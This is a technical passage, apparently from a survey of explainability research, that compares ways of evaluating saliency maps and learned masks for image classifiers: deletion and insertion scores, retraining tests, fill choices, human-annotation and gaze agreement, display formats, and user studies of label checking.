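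They defend the approach by arguing that anyone who accepts the curves as a measure of faithfulness should want maps that maximise them. The conclusion follows from the premise, but whether the curves measure faithfulness is the point in dispute. They also prove that if the best n pixels are always among the best n + 1, the best ranking contains the best set of pixels at every size. Real classifiers may not meet this condition. For example, the best 5% of an image might be one seal's eye and the best 20% a different seal's whole face. No single ranking can contain both, so a high insertion area would reflect a compromise between sizes.

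Optimising a mask for a score is legitimate, and a comparison that includes optimised methods can still be fair if the test differs from the objective. Testing with a different fill for the masked pixels, or with a score that the method never optimised, gives stronger evidence than a small improvement on the original score.

Elisha and colleagues object that the insertion and deletion metrics track the score of only one class. A map, whether or not it was optimised, can therefore do well by marking general dog features without showing why the network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu". They propose tracking the difference between the two classes' probabilities as the marked region is removed.

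### Retraining after removal

When pixels are removed from an image, the class score may fall because the altered image looks strange, not because evidence is gone. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), introduced by Hooker and colleagues in 2018, addresses this problem by removing the highest-rated pixels from the training images and training a new classifier on what is left. Because the new classifier is trained on images with grey holes, the strangeness of the holes can't explain low accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the map had marked pixels that carried information about the label. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that several heatmap methods did little better on this test than a random ranking of pixels. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* reports that its own mask networks passed.

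Retraining has a serious drawback, because the retrained classifier is not the one that the map explains. For the network that recognises polar bears by the snow, a faithful map marks the snow, and ROAR removes it from every training image. The new network learns to recognise the bears instead, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map scores poorly. A map that wrongly marked the bears would do no better, since the new network would use the snow. ROAR therefore measures whether a map covers all the information about the label in the data, rather than the information that one trained network uses. If an image contains redundant evidence, such as two seal faces, a map has to cover every copy to do well.

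Accuracy can also stay high because the new classifier can predict the label from the shape of the holes, a form of leakage that Jethani and colleagues demonstrated. A fixed fill makes the holes easy to detect, and researchers later found that it can distort the results, which led to ROAD, a test that uses less conspicuous fills. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since comparing ten methods at five levels of removal requires training fifty new classifiers.

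### The choice of fill

The choice of fill affects the test result and, for masks, the map itself. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) measured how well different fills hide an object. They cut the birds out of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps in four ways and ran Inception v3 on the results.

| Fill in place of the bird | Images still classified correctly |
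| --- | --- |
| Original photograph | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blur, the default in most mask methods, left more than a quarter of the birds recognisable. In another set of 2,000 photographs, blurring the whole image left the correct class with an average probability of 0.32. Noise removes the most evidence but looks the least like a photograph.

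Unnatural fills can lower the score even when the evidence stays visible. In one photograph of a freight car, covering part of the car with grey lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.83 to 0.39. Covering scattered parts of the background while the car stayed visible lowered it to 0.003. The grey pattern itself seems to be the cause. Agarwal and Nguyen made 100,000 such images with LIME, a method that greys out random groups of similar neighbouring pixels and estimates the effect of each group. The classifier labelled about a fifth of them jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom).

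They then replaced the usual fill in three methods with content from DeepFill, a network trained to complete missing parts of photographs. The methods were a sliding patch, which is normally grey, LIME, and MP2, their own variant of Fong and Vedaldi's deletion mask. MP2 drops the penalties on size and roughness. It starts with nothing hidden and adds two mask cells at a time, chosen by their gradients, until the class probability reaches chance level. The table gives deletion scores for ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of scenes. Lower scores are better.

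| Method | ImageNet, usual fill | ImageNet, generated fill | Places365, usual fill | Places365, generated fill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sliding patch | 0.200 | 0.177 | 0.256 | 0.194 |
| LIME | 0.136 | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.158 |
| MP2 | 0.153 | 0.131 | 0.198 | 0.187 |
| Random map | 0.208 | – | 0.215 | – |

All three methods improved on both datasets. This result is more convincing than most improvements of this size because the deletion test set pixels to zero instead of using the generated content, so the methods had not optimised for the test's own fill. (The paper names the mask with generated fill as the best method on this score, but LIME scores best in its reported figures.) The table also gives reason for caution about the test, because the sliding patch with its usual grey fill barely beat a random map on ImageNet and did worse than one on Places365.

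The original 2017 mask scored 0.165 on ImageNet, so MP2's new search accounts for about a third of the mask's total improvement and the generated fill for the rest. On object localisation, which tests agreement with humans, the new search cut the error from 29.4% to 24.4%, and the generated fill lowered it only to 24.0%.

The standard reply is that a generator brings its own assumptions, and Agarwal and Nguyen's examples support this. When the patch covered part of the freight car, DeepFill filled the gap with more freight car. The probability then falls less, and the map shows that part as less important, because the generator could predict it from the rest of the image. The map therefore depends on both networks, and marks the parts that the classifier uses and the generator cannot predict.

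The problem is worse for preservation masks. When DeepFill was given only a bird, it had to generate the surroundings, which it was not trained to do, and it put feathers and beaks in the background. A preservation search with this fill could hide most of the bird and let the generator restore parts of it. For this reason, Agarwal and Nguyen use generated fills only for deletion. FIDO-CA, an earlier method that uses the same generator for preservation, had a deletion score of 0.164 on ImageNet, compared with 0.131 for their mask. The two searches also differ in other ways, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the fill alone.

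Generated content is thus a reasonable fill for removing an object from a scene like those in the generator's training data. It works poorly for unusual images and for testing how much the classifier depends on background and object appearing together. A generator trained on the same photographs as the classifier has learned the same associations, so it may replace a removed object or background with a similar one.

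No other fill is neutral. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed deletion scores for more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs while varying the fill. The ranking of the methods for the same ResNet-50 changed so much that a researcher could pick a fill to favour a particular method.

Even for a fixed linear classifier, the best ranking of pixels can depend on how the pixels are changed. Take the two-pixel classifier f = 3x₁ + x₂ and the image (1, 5). Setting a pixel to zero lowers the score by 3 for the first pixel and by 5 for the second, so the second pixel should rank first, as it does under gradient times input. Adding random noise to a pixel changes the score in proportion to the pixel's weight alone, which is 3 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, so the plain gradient gives the right order. For linear classifiers, gradient times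 input, integrated gradients and occlusion are optimal when pixels are set to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when noise is added.

Insertion rankings were much steadier across the 11 fills that Picard and colleagues tried, but they think this stability is misleading. They measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance, in the network's internal features, from the nearest ordinary image. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, and 80% of the area under its curve comes from images far outside what the network was trained on. A method can therefore score well by quickly restoring the image to something the network recognises. In deletion, most of the area comes from the first few steps, while the image is still fairly normal.

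They also found that the fills that removed the most information made the images strangest, and this trade-off applied to generated content too. Most fills weren't neutral, since the network confidently assigned a class to an image consisting only of the fill. They propose a fill optimised so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are all zero. Because this fill depends on the classifier, scores for different classifiers would be based on different fills.

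More reassuringly, Elisha and colleagues found consistent trends when they replaced their default black fill with blur, uniform noise and other fills. They compared ten methods, using new measures that track differences between classes and groups of classes, whereas Picard and colleagues compared more methods on the ordinary deletion score. The two findings are compatible if a few methods lead by a wide margin while the others score close together. It is therefore reasonable to take a large lead seriously if it holds across several fills, but not a small lead measured with only one.

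### Images with known evidence

Constructed images avoid the fill problem because the experimenter decides where the evidence is. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) pasted objects from 53 classes into scenes from 100 classes, so that every object appeared in every kind of scene. They trained one set of networks to classify the object and another to classify the scene. The object is the evidence for the first task but carries no information about the scene, so a faithful map for the scene networks should leave it unmarked.

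One test counts how often the heatmap gives a region of the scene a higher value with the pasted object there than without it. A random map would do so in half of the images. Another test measures how much larger the object's share of the map is for the object classifier than for the scene classifier.

| Heatmap | Irrelevant object marked, ResNet-50 | Irrelevant object marked, VGG-16 | Gain in share when relevant, ResNet-50 | Gain in share when relevant, VGG-16 |
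| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.1% | 2.7% | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.2% | 12.4% | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.0% | 19.6% | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 20.3% | 28.3% | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Every heatmap did far better than chance, and every one shifted towards the object when the object became the evidence. This test is in effect a more realistic version of the weight-randomisation check, since it compares two trained networks. The results favour heatmaps, even guided backpropagation. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the average value on the object was 0.75 for the object classifier and 0.26 for the scene classifier. Its gain in share on that network was small because the 7 by 7 grid is so coarse that much of the highlight spills over the object's edge.

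The plain gradient almost never marked the irrelevant object. But it tied for last place with integrated gradients when Li and colleagues computed insertion scores on ordinary photographs. Grad-CAM tied for first with RISE, which averages many random masks, weighted by the scores they produce. One likely reason is that insertion gives higher scores to maps that reveal a connected, recognisable piece of the image early. The gradient's scattered pixels reveal little that a network can recognise, even if they lie in the right place.

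Li and colleagues left out methods that alter the image because running them on 378,830 test images would have taken too long, so these figures don't show whether masks do better than heatmaps. The closest comparable test of learned masks used generated data, on which Jethani and colleagues found that jointly trained methods missed the controlling number. But those inputs were lists of numbers rather than images, and the failure was specific to joint training.

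The designer of a constructed image knows where the evidence is but not which part of it the network learned to use. Tjoa and Guan generated pictures of simple cells in ten classes, each with a reference map that gives 0.9 to the distinguishing feature, 0.4 to the rest of the cell and 0 to the background. Two of the classes are a plain round cell and the same cell with a bar across it. The bar is clear evidence for the second class, but a network could recognise the first by the absence of a bar, which can't be marked on any pixel. Tjoa and Guan say that the reference maps depend on human judgement. A mismatch between a heatmap and its reference map may therefore show that the network solved the task in an unexpected way.

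Results on constructed images may not generalize either. On an earlier, smaller dataset of the same design, Grad-CAM was as good as the gradient at leaving irrelevant objects unmarked, but it was clearly worse with the ResNet-50 that Li and colleagues used. Li and colleagues also found that rankings changed when they trained the same architecture with different settings.

### Do the tests agree?

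Recent studies mostly find that different tests rank explanation methods differently. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* finds that the rankings from ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually differ. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites LATEC, a 2024 benchmark that tested 17 methods with 20 measures in 7,560 combinations, where conflicting measures made the rankings unreliable. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) uses data built from logical rules and considers only networks that learned the rules perfectly. Many methods still change rank from one measure to another, so poor training cannot fully explain the disagreement.

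Faithfulness measures sometimes agree. *DocXEval* (2026) computed rank correlations between them for models that read documents using both text and layout. Five measures agreed strongly with one another. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with the rest and showed no statistically significant differences between the explanation methods. This pattern may differ for convolutional image classifiers. If the five measures are close variants of the same procedure, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because they would share its faults.

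Some of the disagreement is harmless. The seal table shows that insertion and deletion should rank maps differently when evidence is redundant, and ROAR tests the information in the data rather than how one network uses it. It is more worrying when a test cannot distinguish a real map from a random one. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that one existing measure did not separate random pixel selection from real methods, and that another did so clearly only for a vision transformer. Including a random map in every comparison would expose this problem with little extra work.

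The maps differ as much as the tests do. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The choice of method therefore matters in practice, but published scores offer limited help in making it. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) notes that studies use different fills, datasets and thresholds, so a method from one paper cannot be compared with a rival from another. It uses Quantus, a shared software library, with every setting fixed in advance, which makes results repeatable but not neutral. For example, if the fixed fill were zero, gradient times input would start with an advantage over the plain gradient, as Picard and colleagues proved for linear classifiers.

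## How closely the maps match human annotations and gaze

A map's agreement with humans is easier to measure than its faithfulness, because it requires only a record of where the object is, where people look or what they think of the map, without filling in removed pixels or retraining the classifier. But each measure rests on a different assumption about what a good map looks like, and these assumptions affect how learned masks compare with heatmaps.

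### Boxes and points

To measure box overlap, researchers threshold the map, draw the tightest box around what remains and compare it with a box drawn by a person. The boxes match if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover, and the localisation error is the percentage of images without a match. This measure is appropriate only if a good map should fill the whole object.

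The result also depends on the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi tried three thresholding rules on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, choosing the best setting for each method on separate images. The first keeps pixels above a fixed share of the map's peak, the second keeps the brightest pixels until they make up a fixed share of the map's total, and the third keeps pixels above a multiple of the map's mean.

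| Localisation error | Share of peak | Share of total | Multiple of mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 46.0% | 43.9% | 41.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | 50.2% | 47.0% | 42.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1% | 48.0% | 47.5% |
| Sliding patch | 51.2% | 49.4% | 48.6% |
| 2017 mask | 44.0% | 43.1% | 43.2% |

The learned mask beat Grad-CAM under all three rules but beat the plain gradient under only two. Changing the rule shifted guided backpropagation's result by 8 points, twice the mask's lead over Grad-CAM in the first column. Under every rule, Grad-CAM did slightly worse than the 46.3% that Dabkowski and Gal found for a fixed box in the centre, so a box that ignores the photograph is a strong baseline.

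The pointing game uses only the map's highest point, so it needs no threshold, and a map can score well without covering the whole object. But researchers compute a separate map for each class in the photograph, so a method has to tell the classes apart to score well. The assumption is that the strongest evidence for a class lies on the object itself.

On about 20,000 COCO photographs, the 2017 mask scored 37.5% and Grad-CAM scored 41.1%. Always pointing at the centre scored 27.9%, and the best method, contrastive excitation backpropagation, scored 51.0%. Fong and Vedaldi also report that the mask and Grad-CAM both scored 30.6% on a harder subset, in which the target class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

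In 2019, Fong and colleagues repeated the comparison with extremal perturbations on two networks and two datasets. The RISE method averages many random masks.

| Pointing game, hits | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre of the image | 69.6% | 69.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Gradient | 76.3% | 72.3% | 37.7% | 35.0% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 79.9% | 90.7% | 49.7% | 58.5% |
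| RISE | 86.9% | 86.4% | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0% | 88.9% | 51.5% | 56.5% |

Extremal perturbations led only on VOC with VGG-16. Grad-CAM beat them by 0.8 to 2.7 points in the other three combinations of dataset and network. These gaps are small compared with the effect of changing the network, which shifted contrastive excitation backpropagation's VOC score by almost 11 points. The VOC scores also overstate how well the methods locate objects, since pointing at the centre of the image already scores 69.6%. On the harder VOC images, where the centre scores 42.4%, extremal perturbations still beat Grad-CAM with VGG-16, but Grad-CAM's lead with ResNet-50 grew to 3.6 points.

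Neither approach has a general advantage on these measures. Learned masks improved a great deal relative to Grad-CAM between 2017 and 2019, but did not consistently outperform it.

### Why a minimal mask is at a disadvantage

Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their mask to do well on these tests, because the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the score is often only part of the object. Suppose a dog fills a 100-by-100-pixel box and the mask marks only its face, in a 40-by-40 box. The overlap is 1,600/10,000, or 0.16, so the image counts as an error even if the classifier relies on exactly the face. A square box inside the dog's box would have to measure about 71 by 71 to pass.

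For the comparison, Fong and Vedaldi searched for masks that suppressed the five most probable classes together instead of one, and they weighted the penalties differently. The 44.0% therefore comes from slightly different masks than those in their other experiments.

The pointing game should penalize small masks less, since a point on the dog's face is a hit. But a mask with values near 0 and 1 has no single highest point, so Fong and colleagues computed four masks for each class, with areas from 2.5% to 20% of the image on VOC and from 1.8% to 10% on COCO. They added the four masks together and blurred the sum, with a blur width of 9% of the image's shorter side. The highest point then tends to fall where the masks overlap. The 88.0% score therefore depends on this procedure as well as the masks, and it is for the combined map rather than a single extremal mask.

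A mask can also lose points for being right, as when it marks the spoon that the chocolate sauce classifier relies on.

The learned mask's 2017 result is probably due more to its optimisation, particularly the penalties that made it miss very small objects, than to small masks or spurious features. Fong and Vedaldi also tried a simpler search that blurs circles of different sizes, keeps the tenth that lower the classifier's score most, and points to the centre of the smallest. It scored 42.3% on COCO, above both Grad-CAM and the learned mask, and a version with circles of one fixed size scored 45.4%. Both searches did better than the mask even though they use the same kind of fill and the first also favours small regions.

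### Annotators, raters and radiologists

An outline gives every pixel of an object equal weight, although people consider some parts more important than others. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked ten people per image to draw around the areas most representative of the object. They combined the drawings into a graded mask, with higher values in areas that more people had marked. For animals, people tended to choose the face. Fong and Vedaldi's masks also removed more from the face than from the feet.

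They then compared Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs with both the graded masks and ordinary outlines, scoring each match as one minus the average difference per pixel. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.90, so the cheaper outlines would be good enough for many purposes.

Two hundred people rated from 1 to 10 how well the maps explained the object. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the graded-mask scores and 0.27 with the outline scores. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for 18% and 7% of the variation in ratings, respectively. Improving a method's overlap with outlines may therefore do little to raise people's ratings.

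Some of the mismatch came from the raters. They penalized missing parts of the object more than extra background, and they rated LIME's blocky maps lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones. They gave no map less than 3, although several maps scored below 0.3 against both kinds of mask. Most of these marked only one animal in a photograph of several. As with the two seals, one animal may be enough for the classifier, so the raters were not necessarily wrong to be lenient.

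To remove imprecise drawing from the graded masks, Mohseni and colleagues cut away everything outside the object's outline. The final masks would therefore not show a background region even if annotators had thought it mattered. This makes the benchmark unsuitable for testing whether a classifier uses the background, and they state that it does not measure fidelity to the model.

Radiologists outlined each finding on a set of chest X-rays, and a second group of radiologists marked the same images to provide a human standard. For nine of ten findings, Grad-CAM's highest point landed inside the first group's outline less often than the second group's chosen point did. Grad-CAM came close to the human standard for an enlarged heart, which is big and compact. It did worst on lung lesions, which are small and often occur in several places, and it often spread one large highlight over separate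 findings. But for some findings, the radiologists' own outlines overlapped very little. A low overlap score can therefore reflect a vague boundary as well as a poor map, so the pointing game is a fairer test when experts agree on where a finding is but not on its exact boundary.

### Comparisons with gaze

Researchers can use eye tracking to compare heatmaps with where people look, without asking them what they consider important. They record where viewers' eyes rest, blur these fixations into a smooth map and compare it with the heatmap, often by correlating their pixel values. This comparison assumes that people look at the parts of an image they use to identify what it shows, and that a good classifier would use the same parts.

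How well a heatmap matches human gaze depends partly on the instructions given to the viewers. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared Grad-CAM maps for two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and Xception, with gaze recorded on 144 ImageNet photographs. In one task, viewers named the object as fast as they could. In another, they typed an explanation of the label, as if for a young child. The maps matched the gaze from the explanation task more closely. Viewers may look at just enough to name the object, but at everything relevant when they have to explain the label.

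Liu and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests on the gaze maps, treating them as explanations of the classifiers. The gaze maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM's maps. People and networks seem to have relied on somewhat different features, even though both networks classified about 90% of the photographs correctly.

The next experiment trained the heatmap to match human gaze. It kept Grad-CAM's components and added eight trainable parameters. Four set the weight of positive and negative values, and four set the strength and width of two blurs. The correlation with gaze from the explanation task rose above 0.7, while faithfulness fell slightly on most measures. The classifiers did not change, so the gain in human agreement came entirely from changes to how the heatmap was computed.

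*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to other architectures, covering ResNet-50, a vision transformer, and Vision Mamba, which processes image patches as a sequence. The gaze data came from 25 non-experts telling bird species apart, one radiologist reading chest X-rays, and 20 people looking freely at faces. Each architecture needed its own kind of map, so differences between architectures may instead be due to the explanation methods.

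The results also depended on the similarity measure. Jensen-Shannon similarity compares two maps as probability distributions and equals 1 when they are identical. On the X-rays, Vision Mamba's maps scored 0.82 on this measure when compared with the radiologist's gaze, but their correlation with the gaze was −0.01. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the maps mark the right region but give the wrong intensities within it.

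High Jensen-Shannon similarity can also arise because both maps are spread out. For example, if four pixels have gaze shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, a map with shares of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 ranks them in reverse order and has a correlation of −1 with the gaze. The similarity is still 0.97, because both distributions are nearly even. A comparison with a uniform map would help to distinguish this effect from real agreement.

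Results on the same X-rays show that a network can become less accurate as it becomes more human-like. Stefani and colleagues trained the transformer twice, once in full and once with nearly all of its pretrained weights frozen. Freezing the weights raised the similarity to the radiologist's gaze from 0.48 to 0.65 but lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 73.8%, which is eight more errors on the 107 test images. Stefani and colleagues do not treat similarity to human gaze as a reason to prefer a network.

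### The same regions shown to people and to a network

A low correlation between gaze and heatmap has at least three possible causes, as Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*. The network may use unsuitable regions, the heatmap may misrepresent what the network uses, or people may be wrong about which regions matter. The last of these happened in an earlier experiment they describe, where people ranked the parts of a scene by relevance and put the main object first. Other people recognised the scene from fewer pieces when the ranking came from a network's map, because it included more of the surroundings.

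Müller and colleagues tested the regions by having people and a network classify them. They blacked out all but 5% of each of 60 photographs of objects, indoor scenes and landscapes. The visible part came from viewers' gaze, regions that people had drawn, Grad-CAM or XRAI, which applies integrated gradients to connected segments of the image. In the stricter of two experiments, 24 people judged whether a label, such as "lighthouse" for part of a windmill, matched each fragment. The network was the same ResNet-152 that Grad-CAM and XRAI were used to explain, and its answer counted as correct if the right label was among its top five of 365.

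| Source of the visible 5% | People's errors: objects | People's errors: indoor | People's errors: landscapes | Network correct: objects | Network correct: landscapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% | 5% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% | 15% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% | 0% |

(The network recognised none of the indoor scenes from 5% of the image.)

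XRAI gave better heatmaps for objects, while Grad-CAM did better on indoor scenes. Grad-CAM often marked the base of a lighthouse or windmill and left out the more distinctive top. Indoors, it tended to highlight the dishes on a dining table, while XRAI tended to highlight chair seats, table legs and windows. Direct ratings by 32 people followed the same pattern. For objects, XRAI received 8.6 out of 10 and Grad-CAM 6.7, but for indoor scenes Grad-CAM received 7.2 and XRAI 4.5. A benchmark made up mostly of single objects, such as ImageNet, would not show this reversal.

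For objects, the network did better with the regions people had drawn (80%) than with those taken from its own heatmaps (50%). With only 20 photographs of each type, that is a difference of six images, but it suggests that a human annotation can sometimes be closer to a sufficient region than a heatmap is.

The gaze fragments covered much the same content as the drawings, and people recognised both about equally well, but the network's result fell from 80% with the drawings to 35% with the gaze fragments. Müller and colleagues suspect that the fragments' shape is responsible, since gaze produces scattered blobs with sharp edges. The network may have been reacting to the black pattern, much as Agarwal and Nguyen's classifier labelled images with grey patches as jigsaw puzzles. This may help explain why the drawings succeeded even though Liu and colleagues found human gaze less faithful than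 Grad-CAM.

The fragments provide little evidence about learned masks, because neither heatmap came from a search for a sufficient region. A preservation mask limited to 5% of the image would be the natural addition to this experiment.

### The effect of display

People see a map as a coloured overlay, a set of contour lines or a cut-out, and the format changes their judgement of it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed Grad-CAM maps to 90 people, 30 for each format. Each map appeared nine times in the same format with different settings, such as the threshold of the cut-out, and participants picked the versions that captured the object well.

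The format made little difference to approval when the map fitted the object badly. As the fit improved, approval rose about twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for cut-outs. For one map of a polar bear, a participant who saw heatmaps approved six of the nine versions, while another who saw cut-outs approved three. The map had two bright areas with a darker gap at the bear's waist. The heatmap's colours let a viewer discount the gap, but the cut-out showed it as a hole.

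People were also more accepting of maps that extended well beyond the object than of maps that covered too little of it. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, participants approved an average of 3.6 of the nine versions for maps that covered at least three quarters of the object but had no more than a quarter of their highlighted area on it. The average was 2.4 for maps whose highlighted area was mostly on the object but covered no more than a quarter of it. Raters in the experiment by Mohseni and colleagues had the same preference.

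Overshooting maps were most popular at high thresholds, which shrink the highlight, and undershooting maps were most popular at low thresholds. Someone who knows where the object is could therefore raise approval by adjusting the threshold, without computing a new map. The experiment deliberately used maps with an ambiguous fit, so the effect is probably smaller for maps that are clearly right or wrong.

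These preferences put minimal masks at a further disadvantage, because such masks tend to cover less than the object and papers often show them as cut-outs. Neither study tested learned masks, but comparing Grad-CAM in colour with a mask shown as a cut-out would measure the effect of the display as well as the method. A fair comparison would show both in the same format.

### Whether agreement measures quality

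There are reasonable arguments for judging maps by how well they agree with humans. A classifier that is accurate on varied photographs probably relies on the labelled object in most of them, so maps that seldom overlap the object are more likely to be wrong than maps that usually do. If a method does no better than always choosing the centre of the image, there is no evidence that it locates anything. Müller and colleagues add that a map has to make sense to its users, since a faithful map that nobody can interpret may make people distrust an accurate network.

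The objection is that these measures reward a map for marking the object even when the classifier ignores it. Suppose a classifier relies on the object in 85 of 100 photographs and on the background in the other 15. A perfectly faithful map would score 85% in the pointing game, while a map that always marked the object would score 100%. Any map scoring above 85% would be marking the object in some photographs where the classifier relied on the background. The best methods on VOC score between 88% and 91%. Whether those scores are too high depends on how often the networks rely on the background, which the pointing game cannot measure.

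The objection is strongest when a method has its own means of finding objects, such as a mask network's pretrained encoder or the human gaze data that Liu and colleagues used to tune their heatmaps. It is weaker when two methods explain the same classifier without such help. Even then, the higher-scoring method may only have drawn a larger or more central highlight, and a good localisation score is weak evidence that the map will be useful.

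Agreement with human gaze and faithfulness to the model can also improve together. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with object detectors, networks that learn from annotated boxes to find every car or person in a scene. For these detectors, the gaze maps were in most cases more faithful than existing heatmaps, and tuning the heatmaps towards gaze also made them more faithful on most measures. The detectors apparently used much the same regions as people, which would explain why maps closer to human gaze were more faithful.

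A map's agreement with human annotations or gaze is therefore good evidence about the map only if another test, such as the lesion-filling test in the mammography audit, shows that the classifier uses the object. If filling in the lesion lowers the score much more than filling in other regions of the breast, a map that leaves the lesion unmarked has missed something the classifier relies on. If it does not, a map centred on the lesion is suspect, even if it closely matches the radiologist's outline.

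## Whether the maps help people predict or check a classifier

A map can closely match a radiologist's outline without helping people judge the classifier. To test whether a map helps, researchers have to give people a task and score their answers. Selvaraju and colleagues ran two such experiments when they introduced Grad-CAM, and the results of both favoured it.

In one experiment, 43 crowd workers looked at maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and picked the object that each map was supposed to explain. They were right in 44% of cases with guided backpropagation and 61% with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Guessing would give about 50%, so the better method was only moderately informative.

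The second experiment tested whether the maps help people recognize the more reliable of two networks. Fifty-four workers saw maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, which is clearly less accurate on PASCAL VOC. Both networks had given the same correct label to every photograph, so the workers could judge them only by the maps. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, the average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that their maps help people trust the better network.

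That conclusion is based on only one pair of networks. The workers may have preferred VGG because its maps look tidier than AlexNet's, and would then have preferred it even if it had been the worse classifier. Both experiments also tested Guided Grad-CAM, so they provide little evidence about plain Grad-CAM, the version most people use.

Researchers still often ask people only to rate the maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated gradient maps by how much they agreed with statements such as "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." Their answers measure how convincing a map is, but can't show whether the trust is deserved, because the students did not have to predict or check anything.

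### Where a network looks and what it sees

Sceptics doubt that better maps would solve the problem. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) argue in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a network, but not which property of that part did. If the map marks a dog's ear, the network may have responded to its pointed tip, its broad base or something else. A learned mask can likewise show that the ear is enough for the label "husky", but not which property of the ear matters.

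User studies have had mixed results. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 of them, including 47 that compared giving people maps with giving them no explanation. Of these 47, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can find a benefit in one condition and harm in another, and they don't show how large the effects were. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance.

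Müller distinguishes tasks about the classifier, such as predicting its next label, from tasks about the image, such as naming a bird with the classifier's help. Maps helped more often with tasks about the classifier. The largest experiment on checking a classifier's labels combines both kinds of task, because a person can spot a wrong label either by understanding the classifier or by recognising what is in the photograph.

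### Checking a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users to decide whether labels from ResNet-34 were right. Half worked with ImageNet photographs and half with Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. Each question went as follows:

1. The user read a short definition of the predicted label and saw three training photographs of that class.
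2. The user then saw the test photograph, the label and the network's confidence, which is its softmax probability for the label.
3. Most users also saw one kind of visual explanation, the same kind throughout.
4. The user answered yes or no.

There were four kinds of explanation. Two were Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations. The third was a heatmap from a network, unrelated to ResNet-34, that was trained to find the most noticeable object in any picture. The fourth showed three "nearest neighbours" instead of a heatmap. These were the training photographs of the predicted class whose late-layer activations were most similar to those of the test photograph.

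For the main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues used a controlled mix of images. A third were images the network classified correctly, a third were ordinary images it got wrong, and a third were adversarial images it got wrong. The table gives the average accuracy per user on this mix.

| What users saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dogs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
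| Confidence and extremal perturbations | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and classifier-independent heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three heatmaps did not differ significantly. Users with Grad-CAM did no better than users whose heatmap ignored the classifier, which suggests that information about this network contributed little. Users shown nearest neighbours did significantly better than both groups. In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the neighbours showed real lorikeets with blue and orange plumage that the bird in the photograph lacked. A heatmap does not provide this comparison, and it often marks the main object whether the label is right or wrong.

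On dog images, extremal perturbations lowered users' accuracy by five points and nearest neighbours lowered it by four and a half, both statistically significant drops. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heatmaps tend to mark a broad part of the dog's body rather than the feature that separates two breeds. Users then often accepted the wrong label, especially on adversarial images. The dog images were very hard for every group, and none reached the roughly 67% that answering "no" every time would have scored, since about two thirds of the labels were wrong.

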